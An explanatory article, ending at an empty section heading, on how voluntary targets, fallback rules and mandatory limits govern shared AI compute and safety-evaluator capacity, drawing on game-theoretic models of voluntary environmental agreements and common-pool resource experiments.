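# Voluntary and mandatory restraint in shared AI compute and safety-testing pools

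## What is shared, and what voluntary and mandatory mean

Companies, universities and governments that work on artificial intelligence (AI) share some of the resources they depend on. One is compute, the processing capacity used to train, run and test AI models. Another is safety-testing capacity, meaning the evaluators, test sets, secure access and time available to check models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. An evaluator is a person or organisation, public or private, that tests a model it did not build. When either resource runs short, some users have to take less or contribute more. Those in charge can ask them to do so, compel them, or ask first and keep a compulsory rule in reserve. Governments have long experience of this choice with gas, electricity and water, but very little with AI.

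Evaluators were the scarce resource in the autumn of 2026. In November OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, signed agreements with four outside groups to assess its models from inside the company, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR, a non-profit that measures what advanced models can do, took on two of these assessments. Anthropic, a rival developer, reports that it is also giving a METR team "employee-like access". METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Another of the four groups committed six people to OpenAI for four months under the plan in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), so they are unavailable to other developers during that time.

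In July, some testers had already told Axios that they were getting days instead of weeks with a new model before its release (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Several groups often had to share one connection to the model, and they hit its traffic cap before they could test thoroughly.

### Pools, restraint and contribution

A pool is a limited resource that several parties draw on, so one party's use leaves less for the rest. Economists call this kind of use rival. Computing time is the clearest example. The UK government's *AI open access call* (2026) offered researchers up to 8 million GPU hours on Britain's public computing service, with a limit of 1.4 million per project (a GPU is the type of chip that does most AI work). Five projects at the limit would use 7 million hours, leaving 1 million for everyone else.

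Some AI resources are much less rival than compute. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, sorts AI resources into five layers (data, compute, models, knowledge and evaluation, and energy) and calls compute the most clearly rival. Anyone can copy a test set without taking it from anyone else, but once developers have trained models on the questions, a high score means little and somebody has to write new ones. An evaluator's time is more like GPU time, because a week spent testing one model can't be spent testing another.

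Garrido-Merchán builds on the work of the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who documented irrigation systems, fisheries and forests that users had kept going under their own rules, in some cases for centuries. Her findings countered the ecologist Garrett Hardin's 1968 argument that people who share an open pasture will ruin it, because each gains the whole benefit of an extra animal and bears only part of the damage. Ostrom defined a common-pool resource by two properties: keeping people out is difficult, and what one user takes is lost to the next. Compute has the second property but hardly the first, since the operator of a computing cluster can close an account, while a fishing village struggles to keep a stranger's boat off the sea. An operator who can meter and cut off every user has little need to rely on voluntary restraint.

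The people who run a pool can want restraint, contribution or both from a member. Restraint means drawing less from the pool than one would like, and contribution means putting something in, such as money, staff, computing time or access to a model. A free rider benefits from the others' restraint or contribution without matching it. Under Ostrom's principles, the rules on what members take should fit the rules on what they give. In Garrido-Merchán's reading, a pool whose members take without giving is unstable.

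Restraint can work immediately because it only divides what already exists. Contribution enlarges the pool, but slowly, since it takes more than a few weeks to turn money into trained evaluators. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, CNBC reported. It still had fewer than 50 staff in October.

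Restraint is also awkward to ask for in safety testing, because a developer that uses fewer evaluator hours may simply have tested its model less. Useful restraint would mean delaying a launch until the evaluators had finished with a competitor's model. Most proposals therefore concern contributions. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though developers give it access to models and free use of them. Anthropic has said that long-term funding for evaluators should come from "pooled or government sources". Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, made the same case in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). She worries that a developer that pays its own evaluator can shop around for a lenient one, as sellers of bonds did with rating agencies before the crash of 2008.

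### Four regimes, in order of force

Arrangements for restraint or contribution differ in who sets the level, who measures it and what follows a breach.

| Regime | Who sets the level | Who measures | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare appeal | Nobody; the request is only for "less" or "more" | Usually nobody | Nothing, or some embarrassment |
| Voluntary target | The body that issues it, or the parties by agreement | Often the parties themselves, sometimes a public body | Criticism, but no legal penalty |
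| Voluntary target with a fallback | As for a voluntary target; a law or contract also provides for the compulsory level | A body whose figures the other parties accept | The compulsory rule can take effect |
| Mandatory limit | A legislature, regulator or operator, through law or contract | A regulator or operator, often by meter | A fine, loss of access or another stated penalty |

President Trump's September 2026 accord with technology companies is near the top of the table. It was voluntary and encouraged the companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". CNBC reported that it left open how much access the evaluators would get, who would pay them and whom they would report to. OpenAI has since described its November programme as supporting its commitments under the accord, so at least one company treats it as more than a suggestion. But the accord specifies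 no amount, which makes it closer to an appeal than to a target.

A voluntary target is a stated level of restraint or contribution with no legal penalty for missing it. Outsiders can check whether the parties meet it, and each party knows what the others are supposed to do.

A fallback is a mandatory rule prepared in advance that applies if the voluntary target fails or the shortage worsens. The trigger is the event or decision that brings the fallback into force. If the trigger is a missed target, the parties can avoid the rule by meeting the target. But if the trigger is a worse shortage, a cold or dry winter may bring the rule into force even when they have met the target in full. Some triggers also leave the final decision to officials or a vote, so the parties have to guess whether the rule will take effect.

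The prospect of a law is weaker than a fallback. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that two members of the US Congress introduced in July 2026, would write testing requirements into federal law and provide for independent verification organisations, outside bodies that check AI companies against safety criteria. It was still waiting for a committee vote in early October. Fear of the bill may improve companies' behaviour, but Congress has not passed it, and no trigger ties its passage to what companies do in the meantime. California has gone further, with one new law on standards for verification organisations and another that creates a registry of evaluators. But the state had only asked a group of experts for advice on whether to require developers to admit evaluators.

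A mandatory limit is a level of use or contribution that law or contract requires, with a consequence for breach. For example, everyone who applied to the British computing call had to review up to five other applicants' proposals, and anyone who missed the deadline would have their own rejected automatically. Applicants knew the workload, deadline and penalty before they started.

A more binding rule is not necessarily a better one. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that companies may test models for show, and that strong legal requirements can prevent this. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, replied in effect that organisations that test only to satisfy a law tend to do the minimum. Which of them is right probably depends on what is measured. If the rule concerns GPU hours, minimum compliance is enough,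 because an hour saved grudgingly is as useful as any other. If it concerns how open a company is with its examiners, minimum compliance may be worth very little.

### Why a target needs a baseline

A baseline is the level of past or expected use from which people measure a reduction. Without one, "cut by 10%" has no meaning, and the same level of use can meet that target under one reasonable baseline but not under another.

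Suppose a research group used 1,000,000 GPU hours last year. This year the cluster's operator asks every member to cut its use by 10%, and the group uses 850,000. One of its large projects ended in the spring, so it would have used about 895,000 hours even without the request. Its use is 15% lower than last year but only about 5% lower than it would otherwise have been, half the cut the operator wanted. Of the 150,000-hour drop, about 45,000 hours reflect restraint, and the other 105,000 or so would have gone unused anyway.

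In symbols, let *B* be last year's use, *C* the use that would have occurred with no target, and *U* actual use. The reported cut is 1 − *U*/*B*, and the cut due to restraint is 1 − *U*/*C*. The two are linked by

*U*/*B* = (*U*/*C*) × (*C*/*B*), or in this case 0.85 ≈ 0.95 × 0.895.

The last factor reflects changes unrelated to the target, such as a finished project, a mild winter or a recession. The two measures agree only when *C* equals *B*.

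The opposite error is also possible. A group that used 1,000,000 hours last year, needs 2,000,000 this year and makes do with 1,500,000 has used a quarter less than it needs. Measured against last year's baseline, its use has risen by 50%. In a field where demand for computing keeps growing, this may well be the more common error, and it would penalize groups that are expanding and reward those that are winding down.

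Both baselines have problems. Anyone with access to the meter can verify last year's use, but a party that expects a target can increase its use beforehand. Expected use is fairer, but nobody can observe it, so someone has to estimate it, and the party with the best information usually gains from a high estimate.

Contributions also need a baseline, as OpenAI's promise to evaluators shows. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. When the company announced the details in November, critics said the access was far narrower than that, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered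 that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The critics have the stronger case on the ordinary meaning of "employee-like access", since employees can usually read their company's internal messages. But the size of the shortfall can't be measured, because nobody had defined what full access would include.

### The pools that exist

Three large public pools supply compute to researchers. The US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in 2024 and has since supported over 800 research projects with the help of more than 25 private partners, according to the US National Science Foundation (NSF). The NSF is now funding a permanent operations centre at a cost of $35 million over five years (Bruch, 2026). In the pilot, reviewers judged proposals and a committee with members from every provider matched them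 to machines. The committee could change the amount of compute a project had requested (NAIRR Pilot, 2025).

EuroHPC, the European Union's joint supercomputing body, manages 35% to 50% of the capacity of its machines, depending on their class. Access is free, and in return users promise to acknowledge the resource, help publicise it and submit a report, according to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*. EuroHPC is adding AI Factories, sites that combine AI supercomputers with support for start-ups and other users. EU Space (2026) puts the total investment in supercomputing infrastructure and AI Factories at around €10 billion for 2021–2027.

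The UK AI Research Resource has machines in Bristol and Cambridge. Most of what is publicly known about its scale concerns Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 specialised Nvidia chips, according to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*.

Officials and expert reviewers decide who gets time on these machines, and how much. Garrido-Merchán therefore argues that NAIRR and EuroHPC fall short of a true commons in Ostrom's sense, in which users help make the rules. He also finds that shared AI institutions have few penalties for free riders other than exclusion. This finding comes from a qualitative reading of the literature rather than measurement, but it fits the British call, where the penalty for a late review is rejection.

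Safety-testing capacity has no comparable operator. It is spread across government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, non-profits such as METR, and businesses such as Vals AI and Faculty. Vals AI has grown to roughly 30 people. Faculty is part of the consultancy Accenture, and Anthropic pays it directly. Each evaluator makes its own arrangements with developers.

None of these pools is known to have a legally binding numerical target for restraint, though a private contract between companies could contain one without outsiders knowing. The British service comes closest. Its managers reserve the right to pause a project's access when high-priority work or an urgent national need arises, so it has a trigger and a compulsory cut but no voluntary stage before them. In late November 2026, thezvi reported in *AI #196* that OpenAI had suggested developers pace their progress using pretraining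 perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text in its first phase of training. This would give developers a common measure of the speed of development, but the proposal does not yet include a limit or a penalty.

Evidence on how targets and fallbacks perform has to come from elsewhere, and energy and water crises are the best source. In several of them, authorities announced a percentage target for savings, read the meters and published the results, and some had a compulsory rule ready in case the target was missed. Energy and water resemble compute in that capacity is fixed in the short run, operators can measure use, and one user's saving is available to another. Energy is also part of compute's supply chain. Data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and the International Energy Agency, in figures Garrido-Merchán cites, expects that share to roughly double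 by 2030.

The parties are less alike. A drought appeal goes out to millions of households, none of which can change the outcome alone, while only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models. Each company is large enough for its restraint to matter and for the others to notice when that restraint ends.

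## Models of compliance under threat of regulation

When a pool has only a few members, each must consider how its rivals and the government will react if it takes too much. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is one way to analyze this problem. Most of the relevant models come from environmental economics, where the parties are polluting firms and restraint means emitting less.

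### Why members overuse a pool

Suppose *n* members share a pool, and each either keeps to a voluntary target or overuses the pool. A member that overuses gains *b*, after subtracting its own share of the damage, and each other member loses *h*. If *k* of the others overuse, a member gets −*hk* if it holds back and *b* − *hk* if it overuses, so overusing is always better by *b*. But if all *n* members overuse, each gets *b* − *h*(*n* − 1), which is a loss whenever *b* is smaller than *h*(*n* − 1).

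In a hypothetical example, six AI developers normally use 130 evaluator-days each per quarter, or 780 in all. The body that schedules the evaluators asks each developer to use only 100, or 600 in all, to free 180 days for urgent tests. A developer that overuses takes its usual 130 days and gains 30 units of value from the extra 30. Each overrun also leaves each of the other five developers 10 units worse off, because urgent tests that would have protected them come late.

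A developer that overuses alone gains 30 units. If all six overuse, each gains 30 but loses 50 from the others' overuse, leaving it 20 units worse off than if they had all held back. No developer can fix this alone, because one that went back to 100 days would lose 50 units instead of 20. Under a voluntary target alone, restraint depends on whether each developer values good publicity or a sense of duty at more than 30 units.

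### What a fallback changes

Developers have more reason to meet a voluntary target if missing it could lead to a mandatory rule. The usual starting point is the model in Segerson and Miceli's *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998), where a regulator and a polluter negotiate while a law is possible but not certain. If the law would cost the polluter *F* and will pass with probability *p*, the polluter accepts any voluntary cut that costs less than *pF*. Similarly, a developer that would lose 30 units by holding back and 100 under a mandatory rule complies if it thinks the chance of the rule is above 30%.

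The same comparison limits how much a regulator can ask for. Suppose the cost of a cut rises with the square of its size, and there is a 25% chance of a law requiring a 20-day cut. The polluter will then accept a voluntary cut of up to 10 days. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, found that a regulator and a single firm can always reach an agreement that benefits both, and that the agreed cut is generally larger when the law is more likely. With several firms, free riding makes an agreement less likely.

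A developer's incentive to hold back depends on how much restraint lowers the probability of regulation. If a rule would cost a developer 100 units, and the developer expects a 60% chance of the rule when it misses the target and a 40% chance when it meets it, restraint lowers the expected cost of the rule by only 20 units, less than the 30 it gives up. A law that looks certain to pass whatever developers do therefore gives them no reason to hold back in the meantime.

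### Collective and individual triggers

The six developers now face a fallback with a collective trigger. If their total use in a quarter passes 660 days, a rule takes effect at the end of the quarter and every developer loses 100 units, including those that held back. The table omits the 10-unit harms to the others because these harms don't affect what a developer gains by changing its own choice.

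| Overusers | Total days | Fallback applies | Gain to a restrained developer that starts overusing | Gain to an overuser that stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | No | +30 | n/a |
| 1 | 630 | No | +30 | −30 |
| 2 | 660 | No | −70 | −30 |
| 3 | 690 | Yes | +30 | +70 |
| 4 | 720 | Yes | +30 | −30 |
| 5 | 750 | Yes | +30 | −30 |
| 6 | 780 | Yes | n/a | −30 |

An outcome is stable if no developer can do better by changing only its own choice, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. Only the rows with two and six overusers are stable. With two overusers, the total is exactly 660, so they go unpunished, but a third developer that joined them would gain 30 units and lose 100. With six overusers, the rule would still apply if one developer held back, because the total would only fall to 750. That developer would give up its 30 units and still lose the 100.

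Restraint by all six developers is not stable, because the first two to break it pay nothing. There are 15 possible pairs of free riders, and every developer would rather be in the pair than outside it. If three developers try to free ride at once, all six pay. The payoffs alone don't determine which outcome a real group will reach, so economists have studied the question in laboratory experiments.

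A developer has reason to hold back under this trigger only if its own choice may be decisive, which happens when exactly two of the other five overuse. It holds back if it puts the chance of that at 30% or more. Suppose it thinks each of the others has a 20% chance of overusing, independently of the rest. The chance of exactly two overusers is then about 20%, so it overuses. If it thinks each has a 40% chance, the figure rises to about 35% and it holds back. At 60%, the figure falls to about 23% and it overuses again. The threat therefore fails to deter a developer that expects either little or widespread overuse by the others.

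Lowering the trigger to 600 days would remove the two free places. General restraint and general overuse would then both be stable, but a single emergency or counting error would be enough to penalize all six.

A penalty on the individual overuser works better. Suppose a developer caught overusing pays 100 units and the others pay nothing. If the chance of detection is *q*, an overuser expects to pay 100*q*, so it is indifferent at *q* = 30% and prefers to hold back above that. This is true whatever the other five do, so above 30% neither the pair of free riders nor the general collapse is stable any longer. In general, *q* must be at least *b*/*F*, where *F* is now the fine, so doubling the fine halves the detection rate needed.

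The drawback of an individual penalty is that it requires a reliable figure for each developer's use, while a collective trigger requires only the total. The operator of a computing cluster already has these figures. In safety testing, each evaluator knows how many days it has spent on each developer, but someone would have to collect and add up those records.

### Free riders when the threat covers a whole industry

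In the six-developer example, the free riders use up the slack between the target and the trigger. In *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (2003, journal version 2008), Dawson and Segerson removed the slack and still found free riders. In their model, a regulator caps an industry's total emissions and will tax every firm if the industry exceeds the cap. Participating firms agree to share whatever cuts are needed to meet the cap, including those the other firms don't make.

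In the simplest case, two firms each emit 10 units and earn a profit of 100. The regulator wants total emissions of 16 and will otherwise impose a tax of 4 per unit, which would leave each firm with a profit of 64. If both firms cut to 8, each earns 96. If one refuses, the other has to cut to 6 to meet the target and earns 84, while the firm that refused keeps its 100. The other firm still makes the cut, because 84 is better than 64. Knowing this, the first firm has no reason to join, so participation by both firms is not a stable outcome.

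With more firms, the only stable group that meets the cap is the smallest one whose members still do better by taking part than by paying the tax. If any member leaves, the rest would do better to pay the tax than to meet the cap, so the firm that left has to pay the tax as well.

Suppose the trigger for the six developers is 600 days, which requires a total cut of 180 days, and that each developer loses one unit per day it gives up and would lose 100 units under the rule. By the same reasoning, two developers make the whole cut, giving up 90 days each, and the other four give up none. The pair is stable because each member loses slightly less than it would under the rule, and if one left, the other couldn't meet the target alone. Groups of six or three, whose members would give up 30 or 60 days each, aren't stable, because if one member left, the others would still find it worthwhile to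 make up the difference.

This outcome meets the target, but at a higher cost than necessary. Losing the last of those 90 days would probably do far more harm than losing the first, so dividing them equally would do less damage. In the two-firm case, combined profits before tax are 184 under the voluntary agreement and would be 192 under the tax. Firms still prefer the agreement because they avoid paying the tax.

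Dawson and Segerson also found that it can be stable for no firm to take part if the target is so strict that no firm gains by meeting it alone. When the target in the two-firm case falls from 16 to 12, a lone participant earns 36, the same as under the tax, so it has no reason to go first. Dawson and Segerson expect firms to settle on the outcome that meets the target, since no firm is worse off there and some are better off. That seems optimistic when every firm is waiting for another to volunteer.

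The form of the threat affects how many firms free-ride. A tax costs a firm more than cutting emissions alone, because the firm also pays tax on its remaining emissions. To avoid that payment, some firms will make other firms' cuts as well as their own. If the regulator instead threatened an efficient rule that required an equal cut from every firm, with no tax, the target could be met stably only if every firm took part, and volunteering would save them nothing. A threatened policy much harsher than the target can make success more likely, but it also leaves room for free riders.

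Two related models deal with small groups of firms. In *The Design of Voluntary Agreements in Oligopolistic Markets*, Brau and Carraro (2011) point out that firms outside an agreement can gain from it in two ways, by escaping the regulation it prevents and by adopting the cheaper methods it spreads. Shared testing methods would have the second effect, which makes free riding less harmful. Manzini (2000) is less encouraging, finding in *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements* that when several firms negotiate with a regulator, the one with the most aggressive stance essentially determines the outcome. If this holds for AI developers, a target that all six had to approve would be about as strict as the most resistant of them would accept.

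### Threats that lobbying weakens

The fallback in these examples has a fixed cost, but firms can often change the law that threatens them. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, added a legislature that takes campaign contributions from the polluter, and a voluntary agreement that no court can enforce. If the polluter breaks the agreement, the regulator's only remedy is to ask the legislature for a law, which comes later and in a softened form. The polluter therefore keeps to an agreed cut *B* only if

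*C*(*B*) ≤ δ[*C*(*L*) + *x*(*L*)].

Here *C* is the cost of a cut, *L* is the cut the softened law would require, and *x*(*L*) is what the polluter would spend on lobbying. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is how much a cost in the next period counts today.

In this model, lobbying weakens the law, which gives the regulator more reason to want an agreement. But the law is also the punishment for breaking the agreement, so a weaker law deters a breach less. Let λ, also between 0 and 1, be the weight that legislators give to public welfare relative to contributions. With Glachant's quadratic costs, the law requires a fraction λ of the ideal cut, and the largest voluntary cut that the polluter will honour is a fraction √(δλ) of the ideal cut. If λ is 0.5 and δ is 0.8, the law achieves 50% of the ideal cut and the agreement about 63%. If λ is 0.9, the law achieves 90% and the agreement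 about 85%.

An agreement therefore does better than the law when δ is larger than λ, provided the regulator knows how patient the polluter is. Glachant (2007) reaches a consistent conclusion in the published version, *Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements*, finding that such agreements can improve on legislation when lobbying is very effective and neither side discounts the future heavily. The case for a voluntary agreement here depends on the law being bad, so where legislators resist lobbying, a regulator would do better to seek legislation from the start.

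A polluter in the 2004 model is willing to sign any agreement, however strict, because signing postpones the law even if the polluter never intends to comply. If AI developers think the same way, the number of signatures on a voluntary accord is poor evidence of restraint.

Delay, doubt and lobbying can together make a large threat of regulation too small to deter overuse. Suppose lobbying reduces what a rule would cost a developer from 100 units to 50, including the cost of the lobbying. If the developer thinks the rule has a 70% chance of taking effect next year, and counts next year's costs at 80% of their full value, its expected cost from the rule is 0.7 × 0.8 × 50 = 28 units. This is less than the 30 units it would gain by overusing the pool.

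Threatening a harsher rule may not lead firms to show more voluntary restraint, because they fight it harder. Glachant describes a model by Lyon and Maxwell in which legislation becomes less likely as its cost to polluters rises. A rule that would cost 200 units but has a 25% chance of passing is a weaker threat than one that would cost 100 and has a 60% chance, because its expected cost is 50 units rather than 60.

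### Cooperation without a regulator

Members who meet every quarter can also punish each other. In the simplest arrangement, everyone holds back as long as everyone else has done so, and after the first breach they all overuse from then on. The six developers would each lose 20 units a quarter once restraint had collapsed. A developer that breaks ranks gains 30 units now and loses 20 in every later quarter, so it holds back if

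30 ≤ 20δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 30/(30 + 20) = 0.6.

In general, to deter cheating, δ has to be at least the one-off gain from cheating divided by the sum of that gain and the loss per round afterwards. In this setting, δ also includes the chance that the arrangement will still matter next quarter. A threshold of 0.6 is easy to meet in a stable industry, where a unit next quarter is worth nearly as much as one today. But if a developer sees an even chance each quarter that one company will pull so far ahead that the arrangement no longer matters, its δ is at most 0.5, and it gains more by cheating.

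Poor monitoring makes the condition harder to meet. If the others notice a breach with probability *m*, the threshold becomes 30/(30 + 20*m*). It rises to 0.75 when they notice half of all breaches and to about 0.86 when they notice a quarter.

False alarms do further damage because they end cooperation even when nobody has cheated. Suppose the developers notice half of all breaches and have a 5% chance each quarter of seeing one that didn't happen. The threshold is then 0.8, and restraint lasts for 20 quarters on average even if everyone is honest. The developers can limit the damage by punishing for only a few quarters and then starting again, but a shorter punishment deters less.

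The punishment hurts every developer while it lasts, including those who carry it out. After a breach, they would all gain by forgiving the culprit immediately, and if each of them foresees this, the threat of permanent collapse isn't very convincing. A regulator that can fine one developer without harming the other five avoids this problem.

### Responsive regulation and the shadow of hierarchy

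Real regulators rarely go straight from a request to the full penalty. In their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed a pyramid of responses, with persuasion at the base, followed by warnings, civil penalties, criminal penalties and the suspension or loss of a licence. The regulator starts with persuasion, moves up when a firm doesn't comply and comes back down when it does. Most cases should end near the base because firms know that the regulator can impose the severe penalties at the top.

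For the six developers, this might mean a private call after the first overrun, publication of the figures after the second, fewer days in the next quarter after the third, and finally exclusion from the pool. Such a scheme punishes developers individually, so two of them cannot overuse the pool unpunished. It also handles monitoring errors better, since a mistaken phone call does little harm and lets the developer correct the record. Its weakness is that the first steps are mild for real offenders too. If the first two breaches have no real consequences, a developer may overuse in the two quarters when it matters most.

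Political scientists call a similar idea about whole industries the shadow of hierarchy, where hierarchy means the government's power to command. Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, studied industry self-regulation in European environmental policy and found that the threat of legislation made firms willing to regulate themselves. Their finding agrees with Segerson and Miceli's model and is based on actual agreements.

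The threat of regulation has to be believable. The FRONTIER Act, the testing bill before the US Congress, probably is not, since developers can reasonably doubt that it will pass.

Even a believable threat can backfire, as Meyer (2012) found in the case of European shipping containers in *Political Contestation in the Shadow of Hierarchy*. In May 1997 firms that combined rail and road transport reached a preliminary agreement on a new container for use within Europe, which would hold up to 33 pallets instead of the 25 in the comparable international container. In 2003 the European Commission tried to speed up adoption by proposing to recognise the design as an official standard and hinting that it would later subsidise the standard or make it compulsory.

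The industry took the hint seriously, and the agreement collapsed. Road hauliers and shipping and barge operators had stayed out of the technical committee while its work was voluntary, but now they had reason to fight it. Barge owners complained that many vessels would fit only three of the wider containers side by side instead of four. Opponents also lobbied the European Parliament and the member states' governments, both of which had to approve the proposal. The committee never reached a vote, and the Commission withdrew its plan in March 2008.

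Meyer concludes that the theory wrongly assumes firms always want to avoid legislation. The rail and road operators may have welcomed a law that imposed their own design on everyone else. His case is limited evidence about restraint, because the firms disagreed about which design to adopt, while members of a pool disagree about how much each should give up. The voluntary process had also gone six years without a final standard before the Commission stepped in, so it might have failed anyway. But his point about motives still applies to AI companies, some of which have asked for binding rules.

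Suppose one of the six developers would gain from the fallback rule because it could absorb the costs more easily than its rivals. It overuses the pool whatever the others do, but the rule stays off because two developers can overuse without triggering it. With three such developers, total use always passes 660 days. The other three then know the rule is coming and have no reason to hold back. A single large developer could have the same effect if it could overrun by 90 days on its own.

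### How well the assumptions fit AI developers

These models mostly assume that each party cares only about its own payoff. Rival AI developers also care about who is ahead, which a collective penalty does little to change because it falls on everyone equally. Suppose two of the six are already overusing and a third is deciding whether to join them. If it joined, it would lose 70 units and each of the others would lose 110 (the 100-unit penalty plus 10 units of harm). A developer that values a one-unit loss to its average rival at more than about 0.64 units would therefore trigger the fallback on purpose. An individual penalty avoids this problem because an overuser that incurs it falls behind.

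The value of overusing is also unlikely to stay at 30 units. In the weeks before a major launch, an evaluator's time might be worth several times as much to a developer, and a fine of 100 with a 30% chance of detection would no longer deter it. If several developers launch at about the same time, the target is weakest when demand on the pool is highest. A penalty that rises with the shortage would help, although a developer that expects to win the market may still be willing to pay it.

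The firms in Dawson and Segerson's model are identical, but AI developers differ greatly in size and in how much outside testing they need, so equal cuts would be neither fair nor efficient. The largest developers matter most, and they may also be best placed to comply with a rule or to lobby against it. Developers in different countries also face different legislatures. If the threatened regulation binds only some developers, the rest can free-ride however the trigger is set.

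The small number of developers helps in some ways. One of six firms can't assume, as one of hundreds could, that its own choice will never decide whether the fallback applies. Six companies can also monitor each other more closely, provided there is something they can observe. They can count evaluator-days, but the days don't all have the same value. A developer could stay within its 100 days and still slow everyone down by giving its evaluators poor access, which makes each test take longer.

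## Experiments and field studies of people sharing a resource

Economists have paid volunteers to share an artificial pool of resources to see how real groups behave. In a laboratory, they can add communication, fines or threats one at a time and keep everything else the same, which nobody can do in a real shortage.

### Talk and fines in a laboratory pool

The best-known version of the game is in *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992), which examined whether people keep agreements about a shared resource when no outside authority enforces them. The title is a reply to the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who thought promises were worth little without a power to punish those who break them.

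*Common-Pool Resources and Institutions* (Ostrom, 2002) describes an experiment in which eight players each receive 10 or 25 tokens a round. They can put each token into a safe investment with a fixed return, or into a shared pool, where each token earns less as the group puts in more. The group earns the most when it puts 36 tokens in the pool. If each player tries to maximize their own earnings, the group puts in 64 tokens and earns only 39% of the maximum.

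Both results follow from the formula for the return. Up to a constant factor, a group with *X* tokens in the pool earns *X*(72 − *X*) more than it would have earned from the safe investment. This extra return is largest at *X* = 36, where it equals 1,296. A player with *x* tokens in the pool receives *x*(72 − *X*) of the extra return, and gains by adding tokens until *x* = 72 − *X*. If all eight players do this, each puts in 8 tokens, and the group's extra return is 64 × 8 = 512.

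The number of tokens each player has matters because it limits how much a cheat can take. If the players agree to put in an average of 4.5 tokens each, which is best for the group, each earns 162 units. A player with 10 tokens who breaks the agreement by putting in all 10 earns 305. A player with 25 tokens does best by putting in about 20, which earns 410 and leaves each of the others with 92. Ostrom compares the two cases to farmers cutting trees with handsaws and with chainsaws.

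In some treatments the players could talk face to face before deciding in private. In others they saw how much each numbered player had put in, and could pay a fee to fine one of them. The table gives Ostrom's averages for the 25-token game.

| Treatment | Share of the maximum return | After fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| No talk, no fines | 21% | n/a |
| One discussion | 55% | n/a |
| Repeated discussions | 73% | n/a |
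| Fines, no discussion | 37% | 9% |
| One discussion, fines imposed by the experimenters | 85% | 67% |
| Discussion, then a vote in favour of fines | 93% | 90% |

Players who could only talk did far better than players who could only fine each other. Without discussion, players fined each other so freely that they ended up worse off than players with no fines. Combined with a discussion, fines were well worth their cost. The figures in the last row probably overstate the benefit a little, since they cover only groups that chose to have fines, and those groups may have been more cooperative from the start. In the 10-token game, repeated discussion alone raised the return from 34% to 99%.

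Discussion helps players find the best total, but that can't be the main reason it works. Ostrom describes an experiment in which Moir (1995) told players which joint strategy would earn the most. Their behaviour changed for one round and then reverted. This is discouraging for any voluntary target that officials announce without the agreement of the people expected to meet it. In the discussion treatments, players made promises to each other and could see from the group's results whether everyone had kept them. If someone hadn't, they could complain at the next meeting, even though they didn't know whom to blame. Players broke their agreements 25% of the time after a single discussion, 13% of the time with repeated discussions and 4% of the time when they had also voted for fines.

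Ostrom and researchers at Arizona State University later ran another version, in which players steered figures around a screen to collect tokens. Communication was again more effective than penalties, according to the university release *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010).

### Paying to punish free riders

Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, found that punishment without communication had a much larger effect. Players in their game contribute to a common project instead of limiting what they take from a shared resource. Each of four players receives 20 tokens a round and can keep them or put them into the project, which pays every player 0.4 tokens for each token put in. A contributor loses 0.6 tokens on each token contributed, while the group gains 0.6. If everyone contributes everything, each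 player ends the round with 32 tokens. If one player contributes nothing and the others contribute everything, the free rider ends with 44 tokens and the other three with 24 each.

In half of the rounds, players could then punish each other. Each punishment point took away 10% of the punished player's earnings for the round. The punisher paid 1 token for one point, rising to 30 tokens for ten. A purely selfish player would never pay to punish, so in theory the option should have no effect.

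In practice it changed a great deal. The 112 players contributed as follows:

| Average contribution, out of 20 | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Same group for ten rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Same group, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New group every round | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| New group, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |

Players in the fixed groups who gave 14 to 20 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average, losing about two thirds of their earnings for the round. But contributions had already jumped in the first round after the experimenters introduced the option to punish, before anyone could have used it, so the threat alone was enough at first. When the experimenters removed the option, contributions fell at once, so the players had not formed a habit of contributing that lasted without it.

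This result conflicts with Ostrom's less than it first appears to. Fehr and Gächter's averages measure contributions before the cost of punishment, and fines without talk also raised the return before costs in Ostrom's game, from 21% to 37%. The right behaviour is also more obvious in Fehr and Gächter's game, where the group does best if everyone gives everything. Players in Ostrom's game have to work out that the best total is 36 and then agree on how to divide it, and they can't learn from a stranger's fine how much they should have taken.

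Both games gave players accurate figures for what each person had done, and every fine a player paid for was imposed. Compulsory rules with weak enforcement can do much worse. Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis (2000), in *Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out*, ran a similar game with villagers in rural Colombia and found that a lightly enforced quota could work out worse than letting the villagers solve the problem together. Players kept to the quota in the early rounds but followed it less as they learned how little it cost to ignore it.

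### Threats against a group and threats against individuals

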